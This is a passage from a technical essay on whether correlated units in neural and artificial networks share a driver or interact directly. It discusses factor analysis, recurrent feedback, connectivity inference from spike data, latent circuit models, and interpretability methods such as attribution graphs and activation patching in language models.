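For neurons that are rarely active, they usually are correlated. Let δᵢ be the deviation of input i from its activity rate pᵢ. The relation between the interaction term δᵢδⱼ and the single input δᵢ is

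E[δᵢ²δⱼ] = (1 − 2pᵢ) Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The factor 1 − 2pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of time that input i is active, is zero for an input that is active half the time. The median hippocampal neuron is active in only 1.3 percent of time bins, so the factor is about 0.97, and almost all of the covariance between two inputs carries over.

Safaai and Sabatini demonstrate the effect by simulating responses that depend only on products of inputs. With independent inputs, the additive model captured none of the inputs' information about the response. It captured 84 percent when the on-off inputs were strongly correlated through a common factor, but almost none with Gaussian inputs and the same correlation.

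In another simulation, eight inputs form four pairs, and each pair affects the response only if exactly one of its two inputs is active. Both inputs of a pair are active together only 0.5 percent of the time, so on the patterns that usually occur, this rule looks the same as one in which each input adds to the response. The additive model captured 91 percent of the available information and predicted triplet correlations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99. When all input patterns were equally common, it captured almost none of the information. Accurate prediction of triplet correlations is therefore not evidence that inputs don't interact. Similarly, in a third simulation, a model that used only present inputs could predict delayed correlations even when the response depended only on past inputs.

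#### The reweighting test

Safaai and Sabatini examined three inputs at a time in the hippocampal recording that Lynn had used. Three on-off inputs have eight possible patterns, so they could estimate the probability of a response to each. They then kept these eight probabilities fixed and changed only how much weight each pattern received. If a neuron adds its inputs, an additive model should fit well under any weights.

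Across 776 sets of inputs, the additive model captured a median of 75 percent of the available information with the weights found in the data, 68 percent with weights that treated the inputs as independent, and 46 percent with equal weights for all eight patterns. Of the 674 sets in which it had captured at least half of the information, 324 fell below half with equal weights. This drop never occurred in 13,480 simulations of additive neurons, so sampling error can't explain it.

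The researchers deliberately chose sets of inputs in which absorption was likely, so the 324 cases don't show that half of hippocampal neurons combine inputs in complex ways. When they chose inputs without regard to the response, 259 of 350 sets that had passed the first test failed with equal weights. This sample wasn't representative either, because it included only inputs that were active together often enough. In the visual cortex, where the recordings allowed only two inputs at a time, 75 of 182 sets failed for natural images and 53 of 173 for spontaneous activity.

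Equal weighting is also a severe test. In the typical hippocampal set, the rarest pattern occurred 0.3 percent of the time but received a weight of 12.5 percent. An additive model can summarize a neuron's normal behavior well and still fail on patterns the neuron almost never receives. The milder test, which treated the inputs as independent, reduced the median only from 75 to 68 percent.

Safaai and Sabatini also measured interaction directly, by checking whether the effect of one input on the log-odds of a response changes with another input. The size of this change, called the interaction contrast, is zero for an additive neuron. The largest contrast in each set had a median size of 2.44, compared with 0.44 in simulated additive data, and it exceeded what chance would produce in 673 of the 674 sets.

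A shared driver can produce even this contrast. Suppose that a driver is on 10 percent of the time, and three unconnected neurons are each active half the time when it is on and 1 percent of the time when it is off. Predicting one neuron from the other two gives a contrast of −2.7, because one active neuron is already strong evidence that the driver is on, and a second adds little. The comparison data don't cover this case because they were simulated with a response that is additive in the three chosen inputs alone. Safaai and Sabatini say that fitted weights can absorb common drive, and that how neurons combine inputs remains an open question.

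In an artificial network, the formula h = Wa + b already specifies how a unit combines its inputs from the previous layer. An analyst who instead fitted the additive model to units within one layer could find strong "direct dependencies" between units that the architecture prevents from acting on each other.

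## Recurrent networks, where interaction can create the factors

Units in a recurrent network influence one another from step to step, and these interactions can produce exactly the covariances that a shared factor would, even without a common external input.

### How feedback produces a factor

Take a linear network in which each unit's activation is a weighted sum of all the units' activations plus private noise:

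x = Vx + ε.

Here Vᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The noise terms are independent, and their variances form the diagonal of the matrix Λ. Rearranging gives x = (I − V)⁻¹ε. Multiplying x by its own transpose and averaging then gives the covariance matrix

C = (I − V)⁻¹ Λ (I − V)⁻ᵀ,

where the superscript −T stands for the transposed inverse.

If the feedback is too weak to make activity grow without limit, (I − V)⁻¹ equals I + V + V² + V³ + …. Entry (i, j) of V² sums the effects of all two-connection routes from unit j to unit i, V³ does the same for three-connection routes, and so on. The covariance of two units therefore depends on all the routes between them and on all the routes that lead to each of them from a shared third unit.

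Now let V = 0.8uuᵀ, where u is a vector of length 1, and let every noise term have variance 1. Each unit then receives 0.8 times the network's activity along u, scaled by the unit's own entry in u. A disturbance of size 1 along u returns as 0.8, then as 0.64, and so on, for a total of 5. The variance along u is therefore 25. Disturbances at right angles to u produce no feedback, so the variance in those directions stays at 1, and

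C = I + 24uuᵀ.

This is the covariance of a one-factor model with unique variances of 1 and loadings of √24 u. Factor analysis fits it perfectly and returns u as a shared factor, although no outside driver exists. With 100 units and equal entries of 0.1 in u, each connection has strength 0.008, yet every pair of units has a correlation of 0.19 and the direction u accounts for a fifth of the total variance.

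The variance along u rises steeply with the strength of the feedback, from 4 at a strength of 0.5 to 100 at 0.9. A dominant factor can therefore mean that a network is close to instability rather than that it receives a strong common input. Negative feedback reduces the variance. With V = −0.8uuᵀ, the variance along u is 0.31, less than if the units had no connections.

When connections are not symmetric, the factor may not match any pattern in the wiring. Suppose V = 0.8uvᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Activity along v then excites u, which excites nothing. The direction of greatest variance lies between them, 34 degrees from u and 56 degrees from v, so an analyst would find a blend of the pattern that sends the signal and the pattern that receives it.

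### What time adds

The value of 25 assumes that each noise value lasts long enough for the network to settle. If the connections act with a delay of one step and the noise is new at every step, the network follows

xₜ = Vxₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

The direction u still stands out, but its variance at any one moment is only 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78, because successive noise values are independent and don't reinforce one another.

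The delay also provides information that static data lack. Multiplying the equation by the transpose of xₜ₋₁ and averaging gives C₁ = VC₀, where C₀ is the covariance within a step and C₁ is the covariance between each step and the one before. So V = C₁C₀⁻¹, which is the same as regressing each unit on all the units at the previous step. With enough data from every unit, this regression recovers 0.8uuᵀ exactly.

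A slow outside driver can still produce false connections in the regression. Suppose the units are unconnected but share an input that gives them the same C₀ and has a correlation of 0.8 from one step to the next. The regression returns apparent connections of 0.51uuᵀ, but the activity it leaves unexplained has a variance of 2.05 along u and 1 in other directions. In the recurrent network, the unexplained activity is independent noise with variance 1 in every direction. Correlation in the unexplained activity therefore suggests that the estimated connections include the effect of a shared driver.

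#### Fast traces and slow traces

In a biological network, signals take varying amounts of time to cross a connection, so there is no single time step to regress on. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) show in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* how to use the difference in speed between direct and indirect routes. They prove that the formula for C also holds, at each frequency ω, for a broad class of large nonlinear networks. V then combines the strength of each connection, its time course and the responsiveness of the receiving neuron. Λ is the effective noise in each neuron, which can come from the network's own irregular activity.

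Expanding the formula by the number of connections involved gives

C = Λ + (VΛ + ΛV†) + (VΛV† + V²Λ + Λ(V†)²) + …,

where † means transposing and taking complex conjugates. The first bracket contains the direct connections between two neurons, one term for each direction. In the second, VΛV† comes from a third neuron that feeds both, and the other two terms come from chains through a third neuron.

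Every connection smooths the signal that passes through it, so its effect weakens at high frequencies in proportion to ω⁻ᵖ for some exponent p. Two connections smooth the signal twice, so their contribution falls as ω⁻²ᵖ. A standard model neuron that receives rapidly fluctuating noise has p = 3/2. Raising the frequency tenfold then weakens the trace of a direct connection about 32 times and the trace of a two-connection route 1,000 times. At high frequencies, what remains is approximately

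Cᵢⱼ = VᵢⱼCⱼⱼ + CᵢᵢVⱼᵢ*,

where * is the complex conjugate. The two directions can be separated because a neuron can affect another only after a delay. In the time domain, a direct connection appears as a fast peak in the correlation and longer routes as slower ones.

Wakhloo and Mizera tested the method on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each with about 100 incoming connections. The neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire units, which add up their input, let the total decay over time, and emit a pulse, or spike, when it reaches a threshold. From 5.6 hours of activity in 200 of the neurons, they estimated the strength of each connection over its first 10 milliseconds. The estimates correlated with the true strengths at 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. The inhibitory connections were four times as strong on average, which probably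 made them easier to estimate.

These are impressive figures for a method that used only 200 of the 1,000 neurons, but they depend on the state of the network. The proof assumes that each neuron's external input is a constant plus fluctuations that are independent of other neurons' inputs. It also assumes that the network's statistics don't change over time and that its collective patterns of activity are stable and respond only weakly to disturbance. Wakhloo and Mizera point out that the same network can satisfy these conditions under some inputs but not others.

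Wakhloo and Mizera relax the first assumption by extending the method to common input that arrives through synapses. The trace of this input falls as ω⁻²ᵖ, like that of any other two-connection route, so it disappears at high frequencies while the direct connections remain. Frequency therefore separates a shared driver from direct interaction in these networks. Strong collective dynamics are a bigger obstacle, because they make a few factors dominate a network's activity. Wakhloo and Mizera speculate that the method would still work if the collective patterns changed slowly enough.

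Experimenters already use speed informally to judge whether two neurons are directly connected. According to *Circumstantial evidence and explanatory models for synapses in large-scale spike recordings*, a rise in one neuron's firing that starts within 10 milliseconds of another's spike and lasts less than 3 milliseconds is consistent with a synapse. A rise that starts after 20 to 50 milliseconds and lasts more than 20 is hard to reconcile with a direct connection. Detection also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 spikes from the sending neuron, a connection has to change the receiving neuron's chance of firing by about 4 percentage points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

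#### A latent variable for every neuron

Ghio and Saad (2026), in *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains*, use latent variables in a very different way from factor analysis. Each neuron has its own hidden on-off state sᵢ, and the neuron fires more often when that state is on. The states affect one another with a delay of one step:

P(sᵢ(t) = 1) = σ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ(t − 1)),

where hᵢ sets the neuron's baseline, Jᵢⱼ is the coupling from neuron j and σ is the logistic function. Given the states, the neurons fire independently. Factor analysis explains all covariance by shared variables, while this model explains all of it by interaction. The hidden states only keep a neuron's own rhythm, such as its brief pause after each spike, from appearing as an effect of other neurons.

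Ghio and Saad fitted the model to 98 seconds of activity from 40 simulated neurons that followed more realistic equations. The estimated couplings ranked a real connection above an absent one 88 percent of the time (an area under the ROC curve of 0.88). The sign of each neuron's summed outgoing couplings correctly identified all 30 excitatory and 10 inhibitory neurons. Penalties that favoured few connections and the same sign for all of a neuron's outgoing couplings helped the fit somewhat.

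The result comes from a single simulated network in which every neuron was visible and received its own external input. The model does not include a shared driver, so it would probably have to represent one as couplings. Ghio and Saad call their couplings "effective" and say they have not yet solved the problems of hidden neurons and shared input.

### When recurrence is strong

Strong recurrence makes direct and indirect influence harder to tell apart, even without hidden units. Suppose 100 units with private noise form a ring, and each unit excites only its two neighbours. When the connections have strength 0.1, the settled activity of neighbours has a correlation of 0.20, and units two places apart, which have no direct connection, have a correlation of 0.03. When the strength is 0.45, these correlations are 0.90 and 0.74. An analyst could easily find the links in the weak network by looking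 for the largest correlations. In the strong network, a little sampling error or variation in the connections could reverse the ranking of many connected and unconnected pairs.

In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's state affects the recovery of its connections. They simulated 512 neurons in 64 small modules, modelled on cultures grown in a dish. They varied the strength of excitation, the noise level and the average length of the axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output). Longer axons created more connections between modules. They estimated the connections with a form of transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past activity improves the prediction of another's.

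Recovery was generally best between two extremes. With strong excitation and little noise, the whole network fired in synchronized bursts, and direct effects were hard to distinguish from indirect ones. With weak excitation and strong noise, activity was mostly random and contained little information about the connections. Recovery usually peaked where population activity was most varied, though not in the most modular networks.

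Even the best results contained many errors. The table gives the highest recall (the share of real connections found) and the highest precision (the share of reported connections that were real) across all activity conditions, so the two values in a row may come from different conditions.

| Average axon length | Recall, lenient threshold | Precision, lenient threshold | Recall, strict threshold | Precision, strict threshold |
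|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 mm | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

At best, about half of the reported connections were real. This is far above chance, because only 1 to 4 percent of the possible connections existed, but it isn't accurate enough to establish whether a particular pair of units interacts. The method also overestimated the share of two-way connections in every condition.

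The low precision is also a reason for caution about the ROC area of 0.88 from the 40-neuron test. When few of the possible connections exist, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false detections than correct ones, and the ROC curve doesn't show this.

Barjuan and colleagues caution against treating inferred interactions as a direct substitute for physical connections. Changing the noise or the strength of excitation changed the accuracy of the inferred map, even though the pattern of connections stayed the same. In an artificial network, connections inferred from activity on one task may therefore differ from those inferred on another, although the weights are identical. Factor analysis would find a strong shared factor in the synchronized state, so the interactions behind a factor can be hard to recover under the same conditions that make the factor easy to find.

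### When some units are hidden

Hidden units also add false interactions. In *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017) derive a formula in which the measured interaction between two recorded neurons is the true interaction plus a contribution from every directed path from the first neuron to the second through hidden neurons. Each contribution is the product of the path's connection strengths and the hidden neurons' responsiveness.

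In their simplest example, neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2. If neuron 3 is hidden, neuron 1 appears to excite neuron 2 briefly and then inhibit it, because the direct signal arrives first. Suppose that, summed over time, the direct effect is 1 and the effect through neuron 3 is −1.5. A slow measurement would then give −0.5, so the excitatory connection would look inhibitory. A fast measurement would detect the excitatory phase, which is also why Wakhloo and Mizera could recover connections while ignoring most of the network.

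The size of the error in a large network depends on how connection strengths shrink as the number of neurons N grows. If the strengths are about 1/√N, each route through one hidden neuron contributes about 1/N. With random signs, N such routes add up to about 1/√N, as much as a direct connection. If the strengths are about 1/N, the hidden routes add up to only about 1/N^1.5, which is negligible next to a direct connection. Brinkman and colleagues find large distortions only in the first case, and they cite experiments that observed 1/√N scaling in real neurons.

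The calculation includes the hidden neurons' average response to the recorded ones but not their remaining fluctuations, so it doesn't cover a hidden neuron whose own activity drives two recorded neurons. Real recordings can contain both kinds of error. Recorded activity alone is generally not enough to undo the distortion. Brinkman and colleagues describe two different four-neuron circuits that produce nearly identical measured interactions.

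### The latent circuit model

Factor analysis includes shared variables but no interactions, and connectivity inference usually does the reverse. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, combine the two in a model whose latent variables interact. With the notation adapted to match factor analysis, it consists of three equations:

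x = Qz
ż = −z + f(w_rec z + w_in s)
o = w_out z.

x again stands for the activations, and z contains the values of a few latent variables, called nodes. Q has one column per node and serves as the loadings. Its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The second equation gives the nodes' rate of change. They decay on their own, receive the task's inputs s through the weights w_in, and influence one another through w_rec, with f a ReLU. The third equation requires the nodes to produce the task's outputs o. The fitting procedure chooses Q and all three weight matrices together to minimize the errors in both the activations and the outputs.

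Rotation ambiguity isn't the problem here that it is in factor analysis, because the ReLU acts on each node separately and rotating the nodes would change their dynamics. Langdon and Engel also assign each node a particular input or output, so the labels come partly from the analyst. A latent variable that nobody thought to include would not get its own node.

#### Eight nodes for fifty units

Langdon and Engel trained a recurrent network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, on a decision task that neuroscientists also give to monkeys. Each stimulus has a colour and a direction of motion, and a cue indicates which of the two the network should use to choose left or right. If a red stimulus moves left, for example, the network should choose right when the cue indicates colour and left when it indicates motion.

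They fitted eight nodes to the network's activity: two for the context, two for colour, two for motion and two for the choice. The fitted model explained 96 percent of the variance on test data. The first eight principal components explained 97.9 percent of the network's variance, so its activity was strongly collective. The activity also changed over the course of each trial. Wakhloo and Mizera's theory excludes both conditions.

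The fitted connections formed a simple circuit. Each sensory node excited the matching choice node; for example, the red node excited the "right" node. The motion-context node inhibited both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes, so the network apparently ignored the irrelevant feature by suppressing it.

The circuit makes a prediction about the real weights. Differentiating x = Qz gives ẋ = Qż. If the large network follows the same kind of equation as the nodes, with weights W_rec and W_in, then multiplying both sides by Qᵀ and using QᵀQ = I gives

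Qᵀ f(W_rec Qz + W_in s) = f(w_rec z + w_in s).

Where all the quantities inside f are positive, the ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the equation holds for all nearby values of z and s, the coefficients on the two sides must match, so

Qᵀ W_rec Q = w_rec.

In practice, the match is only approximate, because the fit isn't perfect and the task's inputs and the nodes' values cover too few directions to guarantee the equation everywhere. The correlation between the two sides of the equation was still 0.89. This is strong evidence for the circuit because the fitting procedure used only the network's activity and outputs, not its weights.

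The solution was also reproducible. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks and fitted the model to each of them 100 times from different starting points. The ten best fits for each network had nearly the same connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. The connections differed more between networks and formed three clusters, but all three used suppression. When they shuffled the activations between trial types, the models could still perform the task, but their connections varied more, so matching the real activity constrained the circuit more than the task alone did.

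#### Changing one latent connection

To test whether the network actually used this circuit, Langdon and Engel changed its weights. If qᵢ is the column of Q for node i, adding

δ qᵢ qⱼᵀ

to W_rec changes the latent connection from node j to node i by δ and leaves all the other latent connections as they were. This follows from QᵀQ = I. The added matrix has rank one, but it can alter all 2,500 recurrent weights slightly. No single weight in the network corresponds to the latent connection.

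The first test weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. The model predicted that colour would start to influence choices on motion trials, and it did in the real network. The second test weakened the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node, and the network made fewer right choices on colour trials, as predicted. A damaged network could make errors for many reasons, but these errors were convincing evidence for the circuit because they occurred in the context it predicted and, in the second test, also in the predicted direction.

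#### Removing the interactions from the model

Langdon and Engel also fitted the model to recordings from 727 and 574 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that performed the same task. The latent circuit again contained inhibition from context to the irrelevant features. Activity along the motion and colour axes it identified was much weaker when the corresponding feature was irrelevant. Earlier analyses of the same recordings, based on directions that correlate with each task variable, had found little suppression.

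To find the reason for the difference, they refitted the monkey data with w_rec set to zero, so that the latent variables could follow the inputs but not affect one another. This fit produced different axes, along which the irrelevant features showed little suppression, as in the earlier studies. Assuming no interactions therefore changed the factors themselves, as well as removing the connections between them.

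The axes from the full model explained 11.0 and 7.0 percent of the variance in the two monkeys, compared with 0.6 and 1.1 percent for the axes from the restricted model. The full model is more flexible, so this difference alone doesn't show that its axes are the ones the brain uses. The researchers couldn't stimulate the neurons along either set of axes, but they examined the monkeys' errors. When colour and motion called for opposite choices, the irrelevant feature was less suppressed on error trials than on correct trials. This fits the proposed mechanism, though it is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

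#### Why a decodable variable need not drive behavior

In the artificial network, Langdon and Engel could test both kinds of axis directly. They trained a linear decoder to read the direction and strength of motion from the units' activity. Motion was just as visible along the decoder's axis on colour trials as on motion trials, which seems to contradict the suppression mechanism. But stimulating the network along this axis had little effect on its choices. Stimulation of the same size along the latent circuit's motion axis shifted its choices on motion trials toward the stimulated direction.

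A decoder finds the activity from which a variable is easiest to read, whether or not later computations use that activity. Suppose two units both carry a motion signal with independent noise. The noise has variance 1 in the first unit and 0.01 in the second, but only the first unit affects the output. The best linear decoder gives the second unit 100 times as much weight. Moving the activity by 1 along the decoder's axis therefore changes the first unit by only 0.01, so the output hardly changes, even though the decoder reads the motion almost perfectly.

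The same problem affects factors. As in the four-unit example, the estimate of a factor's value gives extra weight to units with little unique variance. Neither the loadings nor the estimate depends on where the units send their output, so a factor can closely follow a real variable and still have little influence on the network's behavior.

### One mechanism at two levels

"Shared factor" and "interaction" can describe the same mechanism if the factor's future depends only on its present value and the network's inputs. In the first example, where V = 0.8uuᵀ, Q has the single column u, and QᵀVQ = 0.8, so the latent circuit is one node that excites itself with strength 0.8. The same network has 100 units that excite one another through 10,000 weak connections, including self-connections. The node's value is the combined activity of the units, and each unit receives it as a common input at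 the next step, so it is a shared driver that the units themselves produce.

This condition is stricter than a good fit. A decoder's axis can fail it because activity along that axis may not affect what the network does next. Langdon and Engel's nodes come much closer to meeting it because their connections approximately match the real weights and changing those connections has the predicted effects.

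Interaction between units can't always be described with a few factors. In the ring with connections of 0.45, neighbours have a correlation of 0.90, but the best single direction captures only about 8 percent of the variance, and many other directions capture almost as much. A factor model would need many factors to describe this network, even though its wiring is simple, so it is better to describe the individual connections.

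A factor can also be partly external and partly recurrent. Suppose the network with V = 0.8uuᵀ also receives a common input along u with a variance of 1. Feedback amplifies this input and the private noise equally, so the settled variance along u rises from 25 to 50, and half of it comes from the common input. Factor analysis finds the same direction with larger loadings, but can't determine how much of the variance is external. The latent circuit model can estimate the external part separately if the analyst knows the inputs, but it might attribute an unrecorded input to interactions between the nodes. Removing the recurrent connections would reduce the variance along u from 50 to 2, with 1 from the private noise and 1 from the common input.

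## Checking with weights and interventions

An analyst of an artificial network can read its weights, hold any activation at a chosen value, change any unit or weight, and rerun the same input to see what changes. Lindsay adds that experimenters can also intervene during training. These methods can often determine whether two particular units share a driver or act on each other, when statistics alone cannot.

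### A three-step test

Suppose units i and j are correlated, and an analyst suspects that an upstream unit D drives both.

1. **Trace the weights.** Multiply the weights along each path from i to j and add up the products. Do the same for the paths from D to i, and for the paths from D to j that don't pass through i.
2. **Hold D fixed.** Set D to its mean on every input, let the rest of the network run normally, and recompute the correlation between i and j.
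3. **Change i alone.** Add a small amount to i after the network has computed it, leave everything upstream as it was, and measure the change in j.

In a recurrent network, the analyst should also run the first and third steps from j to i. If the paths from i to j pass through other units, holding those units at their original values isolates the direct link.

| Test | Shared driver only | Direct link only | Both |
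|---|---|---|---|
| Paths from i to j | None | Yes | Yes |
| Paths from D to j that bypass i | Yes | None | Yes |
| Correlation with D fixed | Disappears | Remains, perhaps weaker | Remains, usually weaker |
| Change in j when i changes | None | Yes | Yes |

For a case with both causes, let a1 and a2 be independent upstream units with variance 1, and let

h1 = a1 + a2
h2 = 0.25 h1 + 0.5 a2 + e,

where e is independent input with variance 1.375. Both h1 and h2 then have variance 2, and their correlation is 0.5, the same as in the earlier examples with only a shared driver or only a link. The weights show a link of 0.25 from h1 to h2 and a separate path of 0.5 from a2 to h2. Holding a2 fixed lowers the covariance from 1 to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.21. Raising h1 by one raises h2 by 0.25. Finally, setting the link's weight to zero would halve the original covariance, so the link and the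 shared driver contribute equally.

The second step can mislead without the other two. In one example, h1 is again a1 + a2, but h2 = 0.5 h1 + e, with no separate path from a2 to h2. Holding a2 fixed still lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.38, because h1 varies less and so accounts for less of the variation in h2. A driver can also hide a correlation. The earlier units h1 = a1 + a2 and h2 = a1 − a2 are uncorrelated, but holding a2 fixed makes their correlation exactly 1.

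### Weight paths in a language model

In a language model, the first step rarely rules out a path from an earlier unit to a later one, because units in different layers are connected through the residual stream. Suppose unit i adds its activation times a vector d to the stream, and unit j reads the stream with weights r. Raising i's activation by 1 then directly changes j's pre-activation by the inner product d · r. Researchers call this inner product a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. In a stream with 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in magnitude, so almost every earlier unit has a nonzero virtual weight to every later one.

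#### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to trace how a model computes its answer to a particular prompt. It studies an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. It replaces the MLPs' units with the factors of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each sparse factor reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

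For each prompt, they freeze the normalization scales and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The pre-activation of factor t is then a sum of contributions from earlier factors, tokens and error terms. The contribution of factor s is

A_st = a_s w_st,

where a_s is its activation and w_st adds up all the linear paths from s to t. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. An edge from s to t suggests a direct link, while edges from one source to both suggest a shared driver.

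On a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph had two main paths. One led from the words "plays" and "sport" to factors that promote the names of sports, and the other led from "Michael Jordan" to factors for basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the model's score for "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. So although the two groups were active together and supported the same answer, neither depended much on the other.

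Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They compared the influence of one factor on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier factor in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This is good evidence that paths computed from weights predict real effects, but many predictions about individual pairs could still be wrong. One layer after an intervention, the changes predicted by the error-corrected transcoder model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real changes, but the discrepancies compounded in later layers. In the case studies, the researchers typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so those results are a less demanding test.

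The graphs can also miss a shared driver. If the driver works by changing which tokens the model attends to, freezing the attention patterns hides its effect. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to factors that respond to that option, but not to how the model determined that B was correct. Error terms can hide a shared driver too, because they feed later factors but have no inputs in the graph. An error term that feeds two factors is much like an unrecorded neuron with connections to two recorded ones. The transcoders' reconstruction error was not negligible, averaging about 11.5 percent for the largest version on the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for the largest on Haiku.

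#### Weights between units that are never active together

A large virtual weight doesn't show that one unit affects another in practice, because the two may never be active on the same input. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference. To filter them out, they multiply the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ by a measure of co-activation:

Vᵢⱼ E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ].

This is the average input that i supplies to j directly through the residual stream, weighted by how active j is.

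Suppose i has an activation of 10 whenever j is active and a virtual weight of 0.01 to j, so its score is 0.1. Another unit has the same activation and a virtual weight of 0.5, but is active on only one in 10,000 of the inputs that activate j. If j's activation is the same each time, the second unit's score is 0.0005. The first unit's score is 200 times higher although its weight is 50 times smaller. But if j needs an input of 1 to become active, i supplies only a tenth of it, and something else must explain most of their co-activation. The score is therefore most useful when compared with j's total input. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many tiny weights received high scores. They warn that the method handles inhibition poorly, which makes sense because a unit that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time as it.

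Turner, Wu and Batson measured the effects of virtual weights more directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder factors and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

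To separate a weight's size from its effect, they estimated how much the output probabilities would change without it. For a weight w that leads straight to output j, the estimate is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability of output j. If p is one in a million whenever the source is active, a weight of 3 has about a ten-thousandth of the effect of a weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 10 percent. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the smallest estimated effects raised the model's cross-entropy by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

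Effects along different paths can also cancel. One factor responded to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights came from the token's position in the text. Position also reached the factor through attention, and this input fell by almost exactly as much as the direct input rose (a slope of −0.993). Looking only at the direct weights would have led to the wrong conclusion that position determined when the factor was active, so the first step of the test has to add up all the paths.

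Other work combines weights and activity for individual SAE factors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) predicts each factor's role from weights alone and checks the prediction by switching the factor off. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes two possible predictors of steering's unintended effects: how often each factor is active together with others, and which output tokens it directly promotes.

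### What it means to hold a driver fixed

Two units in the same layer of a feedforward network can't affect each other, so they always pass the third step. Passing it is not evidence for the driver the analyst proposed, and that evidence has to come from the second step.

The second step is also easy to pass without identifying a driver, because holding the whole previous layer fixed removes every correlation in the next one. The result means more if the proposed driver is a single unit or direction, and if most of the correlation remains when other directions with the same variance are held fixed. Even then, the proposed driver may be only an intermediate step. If D drives a2, and a2 drives both i and j, holding either D or a2 fixed can remove the correlation. The analyst would have to check whether a2 still varies, and still makes i and j correlate, when D is fixed.

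#### A factor is not a switch

A fitted factor is harder to hold fixed than a unit because the analyst estimates it from the same units whose correlation it is meant to explain. Removing the factor's direction from those units' activations removes their correlation, whatever caused it.

Factor analysis finds a single factor with equal loadings in both of the earlier 100-unit networks, although one has a common input and the other has only mutual excitation. Subtracting the activity along the factor's direction leaves every pair of units with a correlation of −1/99 in both networks. The test would therefore appear to confirm a shared driver even in the network without an outside source.

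A proper test changes something upstream of the units. If the candidate is a direction v of length 1 in the previous layer's activations a, the analyst can replace a with

a − (vᵀa − m)v,

where m is the average value of vᵀa. This fixes the activity along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. However, if another driver's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, the replacement also removes 36 percent of that driver's variance. Replacing activations with the centroid of a mixture, as in the steering experiments, is less precise still, because it moves many directions at once. Langdon and Engel avoided part of the problem by changing the weights between latent variables instead of the variables' values.

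### When an intervention misleads

Activation patching is a common intervention in language models. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The copied value is normal by itself, but it may never occur alongside the rest of the network's activity in an ordinary run.

#### Activations outside the normal range

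Suppose two upstream units have activations a1 and a2, which are always equal on normal inputs, and a later unit computes ReLU(a1 − a2 − 0.5). The later unit is inactive on all normal inputs. If an experimenter sets a1 to 2 while a2 stays at 0, the later unit's activation becomes 1.5, which may change the output. The intervention activates a path that exists in the weights but that the network doesn't use on normal inputs.

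*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues that found misleading results of this kind when experimenters patched only some directions of an activation. The 2025 paper's method is meant to reduce this risk by choosing groups of directions that carry little information about each other, so that an experimenter can combine their values more freely. The method doesn't help explain why two particular units are correlated.

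*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations outside a network's natural distribution. It notes that some patching experiments multiply a factor's value by as much as 15. Such a departure can be harmless, for example if it has no effect on later layers, but it is harmful if it activates a mechanism that normal inputs would not.

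Strong correlation makes the third step especially risky. The usual measure of how far an activation a lies from normal is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of normal activations. If two units have a correlation of r, raising one by two standard deviations while the other stays at its mean produces a distance of 2/√(1 − r²). This is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.9 and 14 for 0.99. The more strongly two units move together, the stranger it is for one to move alone. A change of 0.2 standard deviations reduces these distances to a tenth, so small changes are safer, provided the effect is still measurable.

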